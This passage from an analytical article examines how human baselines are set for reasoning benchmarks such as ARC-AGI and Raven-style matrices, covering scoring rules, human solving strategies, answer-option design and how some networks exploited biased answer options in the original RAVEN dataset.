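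Suppose ten players complete a level in 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 30, 34, 40, 50 and 60 actions. The old baseline would be 20. The new one is 30, because with an even number of players the foundation takes the slower of the middle two. A model that needs 30 actions would have scored 44% before the change and 100% after it. A model that needs 300 would have gone from 0.4% to 1%. The foundation estimated the overall effect of its changes at half a percentage point, but the leading models scored below 1% at the time. The effect could be much larger for a model near human level.

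The new baseline is the median of the people who completed the level, which is stricter than the median of everyone who tried. All ten players finished the easiest public environment, so the baseline for its last level would be the sixth-best of the ten. Only two of 14 players finished the hardest, so the baseline for its last level would be the slower of those two, and a model that matched this "median human" would have done better than 12 of the 14 players.

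The foundation has not published an average human score on this scale, but its table is enough to set an upper limit. The ceiling in the formula depends only on the number of levels completed, which the table gives for the ten best players in each environment. Suppose that nobody lost points for wasted actions and that everyone outside the top ten got as far as the tenth player. In the two environments where the tenth player finished but some others did not, suppose those others missed only the last level. The average participant would then score 64% on the public environments, so the true average must be lower, perhaps much lower.

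### Machine scores against each yardstick

Machines improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported a top model score of 0.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November.

The highest scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had asked for a similar setup in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed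 GPT-5.6's low score on a setup that discarded the model's reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, by contrast, credited the near-perfect score to the added software.

GPT-6.2 Astra also used the adapter when it scored 100%. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation's December 4 account of the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

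The table shows the human figures for all three benchmarks next to the best machine scores.

| | Headline human score | What it means | Estimate for the average participant | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | The better of two people | 60% with two attempts (public evaluation set) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each puzzle | 53% or lower (semi-private set) | 95.8% |
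| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people completed each environment | Below 64% (public environments) | 100% with an adapter, 81.2% without |

On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is about four points below the headline human score and more than 40 points above the average participant's. Much smaller systems have also passed that average. The foundation runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that this year's winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model, that reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

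On ARC-AGI-3, the best models have probably overtaken the average participant even without the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, above the 64% limit, on private environments that are harder for people too. The published data do not show whether Claude Opus 5's 30.16% in July was above or below the average participant's score.

ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means a model matched or beat the median on every level, but the formula is slightly looser than that. In an environment with five levels, a model could take 7% fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels and almost 20% more on the last, and still score 100%. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which shows more clearly how the model compares with people who completed them.

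### The case for solvability, and the objections

The foundation requires only that some people can solve each task because it defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can. One task that people can learn and the system cannot is therefore enough to show that the system falls short. The people don't have to be typical, but they must be untrained, because otherwise their success might reflect preparation that the system never had. The Decoder quotes Chollet in support of testing models without custom software. He argues that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, a general intelligence should manage without special help too.

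This is a sound way to choose tasks, and in March 2026 it supported the foundation's conclusion. Models were failing almost everything, including the environment that all ten players had completed, so people would have been well ahead by any of the human baselines.

The 100% figure is less suitable as a human score. No one is known to have solved all 120 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Each participant attempted only a few dozen test grids from a much larger pool, so the 100% combines the successes of many people and leaves out their failures, while a model's score counts all its failures. Putting "human: 100%" next to "AI: 95.8%" is therefore misleading, because readers will naturally suppose that people in general do better than the model, or at least that some person got everything right.

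The ARC-AGI-3 comparison also used different measures for people and machines, as The Decoder pointed out at the launch. The human score of 100% measured completed environments, while the machine scores under 1% measured squared efficiency. By the efficiency measure, a person or model that completed every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would have scored 1%.

A low success rate among people may also mean that the puzzle is flawed. If five of ten people give the intended answer, the puzzle may be hard, or it may have two reasonable answers and the other five chose the unintended one. The foundation acknowledges that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are ambiguous and allows a second attempt partly for this reason. Where ambiguity remains, the last few points below 100% measure agreement with the designer more than reasoning. Some models now score above 90%, so most of the intended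 answers can be found, which is evidence against widespread ambiguity.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, raises an objection that applies whichever human baseline is chosen, even if a model outscores every participant. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the ARC result impressive but denies that it proves general intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust the ability is outside the benchmark.

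### What a percentile adds to a raw score

Publishers of intelligence tests handle the choice of comparison group by supplying norms, which are tables of scores from a large sample. Norms convert a raw score, such as 56 out of 60, into a position in a population. Lovett and Forbus's (2017) model of Raven's test shows both how useful norms are and how much they depend on the sample.

Their program compares the pictures in each row of a matrix and describes how they change. It then works out what the missing picture should look like and looks for it among the options. If that fails, it tries each option in the empty space and checks which one gives the best pattern. The researchers redrew the 60 items of the Standard Progressive Matrices and separated the objects in each picture by hand, so the program skipped some of the visual work that people do.

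The program solved 56 items, which put it in the 75th percentile of adults by the American norms of 1993. Forbus described the result as better than average in R&D World's *AI Model Created That Performs at Human Levels on Standard Intelligence Test* (2017), a Northwestern University news release that did not mention the age of the norms. The four items that the program missed were among the six hardest in those norms. The researchers took this as a sign that it worked somewhat as people do, although it solved the other two.

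Lovett and Forbus also tested 42 Northwestern students on the 36 items in the three harder sets. They removed two students whose scores were more than two standard deviations below the mean, which tends to raise a baseline. The other 40 averaged 30.0. People with such scores usually get all 24 of the easier items right, so Lovett and Forbus added 24 to the average to get 54 out of 60, which is in the 61st percentile.

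The program solved two more items than the average student. That is a difference of about three percentage points in items correct (93% against 90%), but 14 percentile points. The percentile gap is larger because many adults score in this range, so each extra item moves a test-taker past a large number of them.

The percentile depends on norms that were 24 years old when the paper came out. Scores on Raven's tests tend to rise from one generation to the next. If every adult had gained two items since 1993, the program's score of 56 would rank where 54 used to, at the 61st percentile instead of the 75th. Lovett and Forbus raised the problem of outdated norms and looked for a more recent comparison. A large study in 2000 found that Estonian 18-year-olds averaged 29.6 on the same 36 items. A student average that was clearly above the median for American adults in 1993 was therefore about normal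 for Estonian teenagers seven years later.

The researchers were surprised that students at a leading university did no better than that. They suspected that the students were weakly motivated, because they were taking part in a psychology experiment and had no reason to treat it as an intelligence test. If so, the program beat a group that was not trying its hardest.

A percentile also applies only to one version of a test. *Reasoning on the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices Test with Iconic Visual Representations* reports an algorithm that reached the 75th percentile too, but on the harder Advanced test and compared with people aged 20 to 62. The two programs may therefore not be equally good at matrix problems.

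To calculate a model's percentile, researchers need the whole distribution of human scores, but the 84.4% human figure for RAVEN is only a mean. Suppose a model scores 90% and people's scores follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the model beats about 65% of people. If it is 5 points, the model beats about 87%.

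## Two ways people solve a matrix puzzle

People use both methods in Lovett and Forbus's program. They work out the missing picture and try out the answer options, but some rely much more on one method than the other. A human baseline therefore averages over people who may have solved the same puzzles differently. The baseline also depends on how much the answer options help them.

### Working out the missing figure

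The standard account of how people solve these puzzles comes from Carpenter, Just and Shell's *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990). They recorded the eye movements of 12 Carnegie Mellon University students, who thought aloud while solving 34 items from Raven's tests for more able adults. The students got an average of 10.5 items wrong, ranging from 2 to 20.

Carpenter and colleagues divided the process into three stages. The solver first compares the figures in neighbouring panels, deciding which ones correspond and noting what changes between them. The solver then infers a rule that explains the changes in the first row and checks it against the second. Finally, the solver applies the rule to the bottom row to generate the missing figure and looks for it among the options.

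All the students worked in small steps. They compared panels two at a time, went back over the same row repeatedly and named one rule at a time, typically with several seconds between rules. Items with more rules were harder. The number of rules, not counting attributes that stay constant along a row, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between items.

To test their account, Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student. BETTERAVEN, which could find more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once, performed like one of the best students. FAIRAVEN always generated the missing figure before it searched the options, much as higher-scoring students did. Lower-scoring students sometimes scanned the options before they had found the rules, especially on harder items.

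### Starting from the options

Psychologists call the procedure in FAIRAVEN constructive matching, because the solver constructs the answer from the context panels and then looks for a match. The main alternative is response elimination, in which the solver compares the options with the context panels and discards those that do not fit. *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) describes elimination as a fallback for people who cannot keep the whole problem in mind. One wrong detail rules out an option, so the solver never has to combine all the rules into a complete figure.

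In the earlier puzzle with dots and arrows, someone using constructive matching works out that the answer has five dots and an arrow pointing left, then looks for that picture. Someone else might start with the options and see that they all have either four or five dots. This person adds up the dots in the bottom row, discards four options and only then thinks about the arrow.

Von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, treats this rule-by-rule approach as a hybrid called isolate-and-eliminate, because the solver works out part of the answer. In pure elimination, the solver might imagine each option in the empty cell and judge whether the row looks right. Von Gugelberg regards constructive matching and response elimination as two ends of a range, with most people somewhere in between, although some earlier research suggested that few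 people mix the strategies.

Even pure elimination requires the context panels, unlike the shortcut that neural networks learned on the original RAVEN.

### How eye movements separate the strategies

Researchers commonly use three measures to tell the strategies apart:

- the number of times per second that the solver's gaze switches between the matrix and the options
- the share of the total time that the solver spends looking at the matrix
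- the share of the total time that passes before the solver first looks at an option

A solver who uses constructive matching should spend a lot of time on the matrix, first look at the options late, and switch between the two only a few times. Elimination should produce the opposite pattern, because the solver has to keep checking options against the matrix.

Carpenter and colleagues printed the full record of one average student solving an easy item with three rules. It lists 60 gazes totaling about 23 seconds. The student first looked at an option after 17 seconds, spent 86% of the time on the matrix, and switched between the matrix and the options three times. After glancing at two options, the student returned to the matrix, announced that the answer should contain a square, and went back to the options to find it. This is mostly constructive matching, with an early check of the options.

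In a much larger study, *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) recorded the eye movements of 210 people who had 30 minutes for the 36 items in the main set of Raven's advanced test. Their main analysis covers the 164 people who got through all the items. Von Gugelberg's 2026 study used a different matrix test with 300 people. The table gives the correlation between each eye-movement measure and reasoning ability.

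| Measure | von Gugelberg and Troche | von Gugelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per second | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| Share of time on the matrix | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Share of time before the first look at an option | 0.61 | 0.23 |

All six correlations have the sign expected if better reasoners use more constructive matching. The larger figures come from a statistical model that removes measurement error, while the smaller ones are correlations between raw scores, so the difference between the two columns is not evidence that the relationship weakened. The two sets of results are also not fully independent, because both samples came from the same research project and most of the 300 people seem to have taken part in the earlier study too. But other groups have found the same pattern. Von Gugelberg lists seven earlier samples in which switches per second correlated with reasoning scores at between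 −0.18 and −0.68.

If elimination is a fallback, people should use it more as items get harder. The evidence is mixed. In the 2025 study, people switched less often and spent a larger share of their time on the matrix as the test went on, which suggests more constructive matching. But they also looked at the options earlier, which suggests more elimination. Von Gugelberg and Troche think the measures may reflect different stages of solving, with people glancing at the options early to get an overview of the problem.

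Raven's items get harder as the test proceeds, so that study could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice or tiredness. The test in the 2026 study mixes easy and hard items. On harder items, people again looked at the options sooner, but switched less often and spent more time on the matrix. This fits the idea that they glanced at the options early and then worked seriously on the rules. Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, found signs that adults and older children used both strategies more as difficulty increased. They suggest that people turn to elimination when they fail to construct an answer.

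Eye movements are imperfect evidence of strategy, since a person can stare at the matrix without working out any rules. They also depend on how the puzzle looks. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, tested 159 engineering students and found that visually complex items took longer and drew more fixations on the matrix. The students also looked at the central panel more than at the others. *Taking another look at intelligence and personality using an eye-tracking approach* reports finding too few clear cases to pick out model examples of each strategy by hand, as had been planned. The test's time limit may be the reason. The three measures are therefore better for comparing groups than for deciding how one person solved one item.

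### Strategy and working memory

Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Carpenter and colleagues used a second puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, to show how closely working memory is tied to Raven's test. The solver has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers taught 45 students a complete strategy for the puzzle, so the students had little to discover and mainly had to keep track of a series of nested subgoals. Even so, their errors correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test.

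Constructive matching also requires the solver of an item with three rules to remember the results of the first two while working out the third. A person who eliminates options after each rule has less to remember, because the remaining options already contain the features worked out so far.

People with a large working-memory capacity should therefore use constructive matching more, and several studies that de Winter and colleagues review found that they did. *Working memory, strategy, and distraction on gF tasks* reports the same tendency in an eye-tracking study of Raven's test and a second test with figures. (gF stands for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.) People tended to use the same strategy on both tests. Those who relied on elimination were more likely to be distracted by eye-catching wrong options, and the longer they looked at these, the less accurate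 they were. These relationships disappeared on a few items that nobody could answer without looking at the options.

Von Gugelberg's results are less clear. People who were better at remembering a sequence of squares on a screen switched less often between matrix and options, but the correlation was only −0.24. After controlling for reasoning ability, this memory score had no overall effect on any of the three measures. The score came from one fairly simple task, so a broader test of working memory might give a different result. Researchers also disagree about whether strategy explains why people with better working memory do better on matrices. Of four earlier studies that von Gugelberg cites, two concluded that strategy accounts for at least part of the link, one concluded that the strength of the link depends on strategy, and one found neither.

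The correlation between strategy and reasoning scores also doesn't show which causes which. Constructive matching may raise people's scores, or good reasoners may use it because they find the rules easily. De Winter and colleagues mention an experiment in which people looked at the options less after the researchers explained the rules. Strategy therefore depends partly on what people know about the puzzles, so the instructions and practice items in a baseline study could affect it.

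### The same puzzles with three answer formats

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of the answer options more directly by changing them while keeping the matrices the same. They randomly assigned 151 university students in an introductory psychology course to one of three groups. The students had 90 seconds to solve each of 38 matrices, which had one to five rules each.

The 56 students in the first group had no answer options to choose from. They built the answer on a computer by clicking any of 24 symbols to add it to the empty cell or remove it. Each symbol can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, possible answers, and a lucky guess is practically impossible.

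The 50 students in the second group had rule-based distractors. Each distractor broke a rule in the matrix, for example by leaving out one set of symbols or by adding shapes down the columns when the rule was to add them along the rows. The 45 students in the third group had look-alike distractors, which the researchers made by varying the correct answer's visible features. In one item, the correct answer was a semicircle with two squares, and the options showed the semicircle in each of four orientations, with and without the squares. Both groups also had a ninth option, "all wrong", which was meant to discourage students from working by elimination.

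The students solved 44% of the items without options, 54% with rule-based distractors and 58% with look-alikes. The table gives these accuracies by number of rules. The column for blind guessing gives the accuracy expected if students with options constructed the answer as often as those without, and guessed at random among the nine options whenever they failed.

| Rules | Items | No options | No options plus blind guessing | Rule-based distractors | Look-alike distractors |
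|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 15 | 47% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 10 | 41% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 | 5 | 24% | 32% | 38% | 52% |
| 5 | 2 | 22% | 31% | 37% | 57% |
| All | 38 | 44% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

On the five-rule items, 22% of answers were correct without options. If the other 78% had been blind guesses, one in nine would have been right, adding almost 9 points for a total of about 31%. Students with look-alike distractors scored 57%, which blind guessing cannot explain. To reach that score, those who could not construct the answer must have chosen correctly about 45% of the time, nearly as often as if they were guessing between two options.

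With rule-based distractors, students scored 37% on the two five-rule items, only six points above the guessing figure. With so few items and about 50 students per group, that gap could easily be due to chance. The 26-point gap for look-alikes is too large to be chance, at least for these two items. On the ten three-rule items, the score with rule-based distractors was nine points above the guessing figure.

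Partial knowledge is a better explanation. Eight options can show every combination of at most three features that each take two values. If a puzzle has five rules and the options vary only three features, the solver can ignore any rule that affects none of those features, because every option already follows it. This may be why accuracy with look-alikes was about the same for two rules as for five. Becker and colleagues similarly point out that distractors in a puzzle with many rules have to follow some of them, because otherwise the correct answer would stand out. The same reasoning applies to the I-RAVEN dataset, whose options vary only three attributes.

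Elimination may not account for the whole gain, because options also help people who use constructive matching. If they make a small mistake and cannot find their figure among the options, they know to try again. Becker and colleagues did not record eye movements, so they could not separate this effect from elimination.

### How the format changes what the scores measure

Becker and colleagues also asked which format had the highest convergent validity, meaning the strongest correlation with other measures of the ability it is meant to test. All the students took three working-memory tasks, and 96 of them took a German intelligence test in a separate session.

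| Correlation of the matrix score with | No options | Rule-based distractors | Look-alike distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| General intelligence | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The correlations were highest without options, as one would expect if elimination lets people with weaker reasoning or working memory partly compensate. Lucky guesses can also lower every correlation by adding noise to the scores, but they probably explain little of the difference. Noise should make a test less reliable, and all three versions were highly reliable, with coefficients of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89 in the order of the table. By the standard formula, a drop in reliability from 0.93 to 0.91 multiplies a correlation by √(0.91 / 0.93), or 0.99, which would reduce 0.54 to about 0.53, still far above 0.25.

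The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest because the groups were small. With 56 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from about 0.32 to 0.70. With 50 people, the interval for 0.25 runs from just below zero to 0.49. The difference between these correlations is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the version without options will have the higher correlation. The difference between 0.54 and 0.35 is not significant even on a one-sided test.

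The intelligence results also come from only about 32 people per group. The model for intelligence failed even the basic check for measurement invariance, the requirement that scores reflect the underlying abilities in the same way in every group, although the model for working memory passed the strictest version. The low correlation of 0.12 for rule-based distractors could therefore reflect a difference in how the intelligence test worked in that group. Still, an earlier experiment supports the general conclusion. Becker and colleagues report that the correlation with general mental ability was also higher in that experiment when the distractors made elimination difficult.

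### Tests in which people build the answer

Several matrix tests now require people to construct the answer. Weber, Jelen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, put the reliability of such tests between 0.87 and 0.96. Scores on these tests correlate modestly with school grades and level of education (0.13 to 0.32).

These tests also record every click, which shows how people assemble an answer. Some solvers finish the symbols for one rule before moving on to the next, while others jump between rules. In an earlier study cited by Weber and colleagues, those who jumped more tended to score lower (r = −0.54). Removing the answer options prevents people from choosing by elimination, but they still solve the puzzles in different ways.

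People also construct their answers to ARC puzzles, so human scores on ARC and RAVEN come from different answer formats as well as different puzzles.

### What this means for a human baseline

Human accuracy depends on both the items and the answer format. A model that solved half of Becker and colleagues' matrices would score six points above the students who had no options and eight points below those whose options included look-alike distractors, even though both groups came from the same course and worked on the same matrices. A fair comparison therefore has to consider whether the model chose from options or produced its own answer.

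The average also depends on the mix of strategies in the sample. Suppose that people who mainly use constructive matching solve 90% of a set of items and those who mainly use elimination solve 65%. A sample with four constructive matchers for every eliminator would average 85%, and a sample with two for every three eliminators would average 75%. A model that scored 80% would be below the first average and above the second, but its score would not be typical of people using either strategy.

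Test format affects the order of item difficulty less than it affects total scores. Becker and colleagues found correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between the three versions in accuracy on each item, so items that were hard without options were mostly hard with them. Human data from a different format is therefore safer to use for checking whether a model fails on the same items as people, as Lovett and Forbus did, than for comparing total scores. Individual items can still change rank considerably. The hardest of the 38 matrices without options had four rules, and 7% of students in that group solved it. With look-alike distractors, 62% solved it, and it was among the easier half of the items.

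## When the answer options give away the answer

A solver could answer the original RAVEN items without looking at the matrix. The correct answer usually resembled the other options more than they resembled each other, so comparing the options was enough to find it. Several neural networks learned to do this, and one of them seemed to perform better than people.

### Choosing by majority

RAVEN's program made each distractor by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues justified this method by saying it would "greatly reduce the computation" and make the puzzles more difficult (quoted in Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, 2020, *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN*). It probably does for anyone who works from the matrix, but it also leaves a pattern in the options.

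Suppose the rules of a matrix call for a large grey pentagon. The program makes three distractors with a different shape, two with a different size and two with a different shade, then shuffles all eight options.

| Option | Size | Shade | Shape | Total differences from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | White | Pentagon | 12 |
| B | Small | Grey | Pentagon | 12 |
| C | Large | Grey | Square | 11 |
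| D | Large | Grey | Pentagon | 7 |
| E | Large | Grey | Circle | 11 |
| F | Medium | Grey | Pentagon | 12 |
| G | Large | Black | Pentagon | 12 |
| H | Large | Grey | Triangle | 11 |

Of the eight answer options, six are large, six are grey and five are pentagons. Only option D, the correct answer, has all three of these majority values, so someone could find it in a few seconds without seeing the matrix.

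The last column shows another way to reach the same result, by adding up the attributes in which each option differs from each of the others. The correct answer differs from every distractor in one attribute, for a total of seven. The distractors have higher totals because each departs from the correct answer in its own way, so most pairs of distractors differ in two attributes. A solver can therefore pick the option most like the rest without counting sizes or shades.

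The trick can fail when most of the distractors change the same attribute. If all eight options had different shapes, for example, there would be no majority shape to follow. But RAVEN's distractors usually changed enough different attributes for the trick to work.

### Testing models on the options alone

Spratley and colleagues were suspicious of some earlier results on RAVEN. The network in the original paper did better on panels with a 3×3 grid of figures than on panels with a 2×2 grid, even though more figures should make the rules harder to find. It did almost 14 points better when the 2×2 grid sat inside a larger figure than when the grid appeared alone. While retraining a similar network, they realised that a powerful enough model could answer without using the rules, by looking for the most common features among the options.

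They tested this with a context-blind model, trained and tested on the answer options without the context panels. If the options contained no clue, the model would be right 12.5% of the time, but it was right more than 90% of the time.

Other researchers ran the same test on other networks. The table lists their results, as reported in the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, alongside each network's score on RAVEN when it was given the whole item.

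| Network | RAVEN, whole item | RAVEN, options only | I-RAVEN, options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 53.4% | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| SCL | 91.6% | 94.2% | 12.2% |

All three models scored higher without the matrix than with it, although another team's ResNet reached 77.2% with the matrix. High accuracy on the original RAVEN is therefore evidence that a model can find rules only if the model cannot compare the answer options.

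CoPINet was the most prominent case. Several of RAVEN's creators designed it, drawing on psychological research that treats comparing right and wrong answers as important to learning. The network repeatedly contrasts its description of each option with a summary of all the options to bring out what is distinctive about each. It scored 91.4% on RAVEN, where the human baseline was 84.4%, and so seemed to have surpassed people. But as Spratley and colleagues point out, the summary also records the options' most common features. On I-RAVEN, where those features don't reveal the answer, CoPINet scored 46.1%.

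CoPINet had still learned something about matrices, since 46.1% is well above chance. The 45-point fall doesn't measure exactly how much it had relied on the shortcut. Another network, LEN, fell from 72.9% to 41.4%, even though Spratley and colleagues had listed it among the few whose design kept the options separate. Either LEN could compare the options in some way that Spratley and colleagues had missed, or the researchers who ran it on I-RAVEN trained it less successfully. The options-only test is better evidence because the model sees only the answer options.

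### How I-RAVEN balances its options

I-RAVEN's eight options are all the combinations of two values for each of three attributes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe the procedure for generating them as a tree, because the set of options branches at each step. In the example above, the program might start with the large grey pentagon and add a small grey pentagon. It would then add a black copy of each, and finally a square version of each of the four.

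Half of the resulting options are large and half small, half are grey and half black, and half are pentagons and half squares. Each option differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three. Every option therefore has 12 differences in total, and none is more typical than the rest.

The balance also holds for a solver who has worked out part of the answer. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, used the same principle in a test for people and explain why this matters. A solver who knows only that the figure must be large has four options left in the balanced set, divided evenly between grey and black and between pentagons and squares. In the RAVEN-style set, the same solver has six options left, and the most common colour and shape among them still point to the correct answer.

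The options-only scores on I-RAVEN are close to chance (12.5%), but CoPINet's 14.2% is slightly too high to be luck. With 14,000 test items, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 14,000), or 0.28 points, so CoPINet scored about six standard errors above chance. Balanced options can't prevent every kind of clue. For example, if correct answers across the whole dataset were large more often than the alternatives were, a model could gain a little by favouring large figures. PGM's options contain stronger clues of some kind, since a context-blind ResNet scored 22.4% on the neutral regime.

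### Why RAVEN-FAIR still leaks

Another team independently replaced RAVEN's answer options to create RAVEN-FAIR. A context-blind ResNet scored 17.2% on it, down from 71.9% on the original but still above chance. Małkiński and Mańdziuk conclude that some bias remains and recommend I-RAVEN instead, but they don't identify its source.

A small leak of this kind can arise when a program varies the distractors as well as the correct answer. Suppose it makes each new option by changing one attribute of an option chosen at random from those it already has. The first distractor must come from the correct answer, the next comes from it with probability 1/2, and so on. The expected number of distractors made directly from the correct answer is

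1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6

In the original RAVEN, this number is seven. Here the correct answer and the first distractor each have 2.6 direct links on average, while the average option has 1.75, counting the option it came from and any made from it. The correct answer therefore still tends to be more central than most, but choosing the most central option often gives the wrong answer.

A leak this small matters little when a model is accurate. If a model solves 80% of the items from the matrix and guesses the rest with 17.2% accuracy instead of 12.5%, its score rises by about one point (20% × 4.7). The leak matters more when a model solves few items and researchers want to know whether it has learned anything.

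### High scores without the shortcut

Spratley and colleagues found a way to keep using the original RAVEN. They required the model to score the matrix with each option in the empty cell, one at a time, and choose the option with the highest score. Because the model scores each option without seeing the others, it can't find the answer by looking for the most common features. A ResNet under this restriction scored only 34.5%.

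Two new models did far better. Rel-Base, which describes each panel and then looks for relations between the descriptions, scored 91.7%. Rel-AIR, which also separates each panel into individual objects before comparing anything, scored 94.1%. Both beat the human average in all seven layouts. Rel-Base's lead ranged from two points when a small grid sat inside a larger figure to almost 15 when one figure was above another. Rel-Base later scored 91.1% on I-RAVEN, nearly the same as on RAVEN, which suggests that its original score did not depend on the shortcut.

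Rel-Base gives a fairer comparison with people than CoPINet did. Its score and the human score both come from original RAVEN items, and only the people could have benefited from comparing the answer options. The flaw invalidated CoPINet's win over people, but models that could not exploit it also exceeded the human score of 84.4%. Their lead of seven to ten points is still uncertain because the human baseline is so poorly documented.

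SCL was the first model in the survey to reach 95% on I-RAVEN. It also fills in the matrix with one option at a time. Its main innovation is to split the description of the panels into several groups and apply the same small network to each, which may help it recognise the same relation in different attributes. SCL has about 137,000 adjustable parameters, less than a tenth as many as CoPINet.

Later models scored even higher. In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) collected the published scores and then retrained the models under the same set-up.

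| Model | Published score on I-RAVEN | Score in the common set-up |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| SCL | 95.0% | 83.4% |
| STSN | 95.7% | 59.0% |
| PredRNet | 96.5% | 88.8% |
| DRNet | 97.6% | 90.9% |
| CPCNet | 98.5% | 70.4% |

The common set-up did not include tuning for individual models or extra training items made by flipping and rotating existing ones, so its scores probably understate what the models can do. STSN's results also varied widely between training runs. The published scores are therefore better evidence of what each method can achieve, and the gap between the two sets shows how much the results depend on careful training. SCL, STSN and CPCNet score above the human figure of 84.4% in the published results but below it in the common set-up.

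Context-blind models score close to chance on I-RAVEN, so a model that scores 95% must be using the matrix. That score does not show whether the model can handle rules that were absent from its training.

### The same flaw in tests for people

Psychologists knew about this problem long before RAVEN. In *Convergence principles* (1981), White and Zammarelli proposed that in some common intelligence tests, the correct answer can be identified from the answer options alone. They set out three formal principles for deducing it, applied them to two tests and reported a supporting experiment.

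Pallentin and colleagues call the human version of the majority trick counting. They cite an analysis in which counting alone identified the correct answer to about half the items in Raven's advanced test. The figures for other matrix tests range from 35% of items in an advanced version of the Bochum Matrices Test to 75% in the Viennese Matrices Test. If counting works on half of the 36 items in the main set of Raven's advanced test, a person who counted perfectly and guessed on the rest would expect to get about 20 right without looking at a matrix.

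Pallentin and colleagues class counting as an extreme form of response elimination, but counting ignores the matrix. Someone who eliminates options from the table above might notice that every figure in the bottom row of the matrix is grey and discard A and G. This takes some understanding of the matrix, even if the person never works out the complete answer. Counting would work just as well if the matrix belonged to another puzzle, so a score based on it doesn't show whether the person could find the rules, whereas a score based on elimination still reflects some reasoning about them.

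A person might also combine the two strategies, using one rule to discard some options and then choosing the most typical of those that remain. Researchers could not easily detect this from eye movements, because someone who looks back and forth between the options and the matrix could be using either strategy or both.

Pallentin and colleagues balanced the answer options in their test, the HeiQ, to prevent counting. Among 76 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on Raven's advanced test, so largely the same people did well on both. Final school grades, available for 72 of them, correlated more strongly with HeiQ scores (0.49, ignoring the sign) than with Raven's scores (0.38). This fits the idea that counting made Raven's scores less informative, but the difference was only just significant, and the two tests differ in more than their options.

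### What the flaw could do to the human baseline

Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey has no human score for I-RAVEN. The new answer options could be easier or harder for people than the original ones, with which people scored 84.4%.

If the students used the majority trick, 84.4% overstates how well they could solve the matrices. None of these studies reports whether they did. But the best context-blind models scored 94.2%, and students who consistently followed the majority should have scored about the same. The group averaged about ten points less, so most of them probably didn't follow it consistently.

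A minority of the students may have used this trick. If a quarter of them followed the majority on every item and scored 94%, the others would have averaged about 81% to produce the overall figure, and the trick would have raised the human baseline by about three points. If half the students used it, the others would have averaged about 75%.

People also have less opportunity than a network to discover the pattern. A network trained on RAVEN receives the correct answers to 42,000 items and adjusts to whatever predicts them. A student sees a few dozen items at most and may never learn which answers were right. But people can reason about how test designers make wrong answers, and those with experience of multiple-choice tests may already know to compare the options for clues.

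RAVEN's options may have been harder than I-RAVEN's for students who did not use the shortcut of picking an answer from the options alone. The table shows a person's chance of choosing correctly if they know only some of the rules and guess among the options that follow those rules. It uses the large grey pentagon and its two sets of options.

| Attributes the person has worked out | RAVEN-style options | Balanced options |
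|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Size | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| Shape | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Size and shade | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Size and shape | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |

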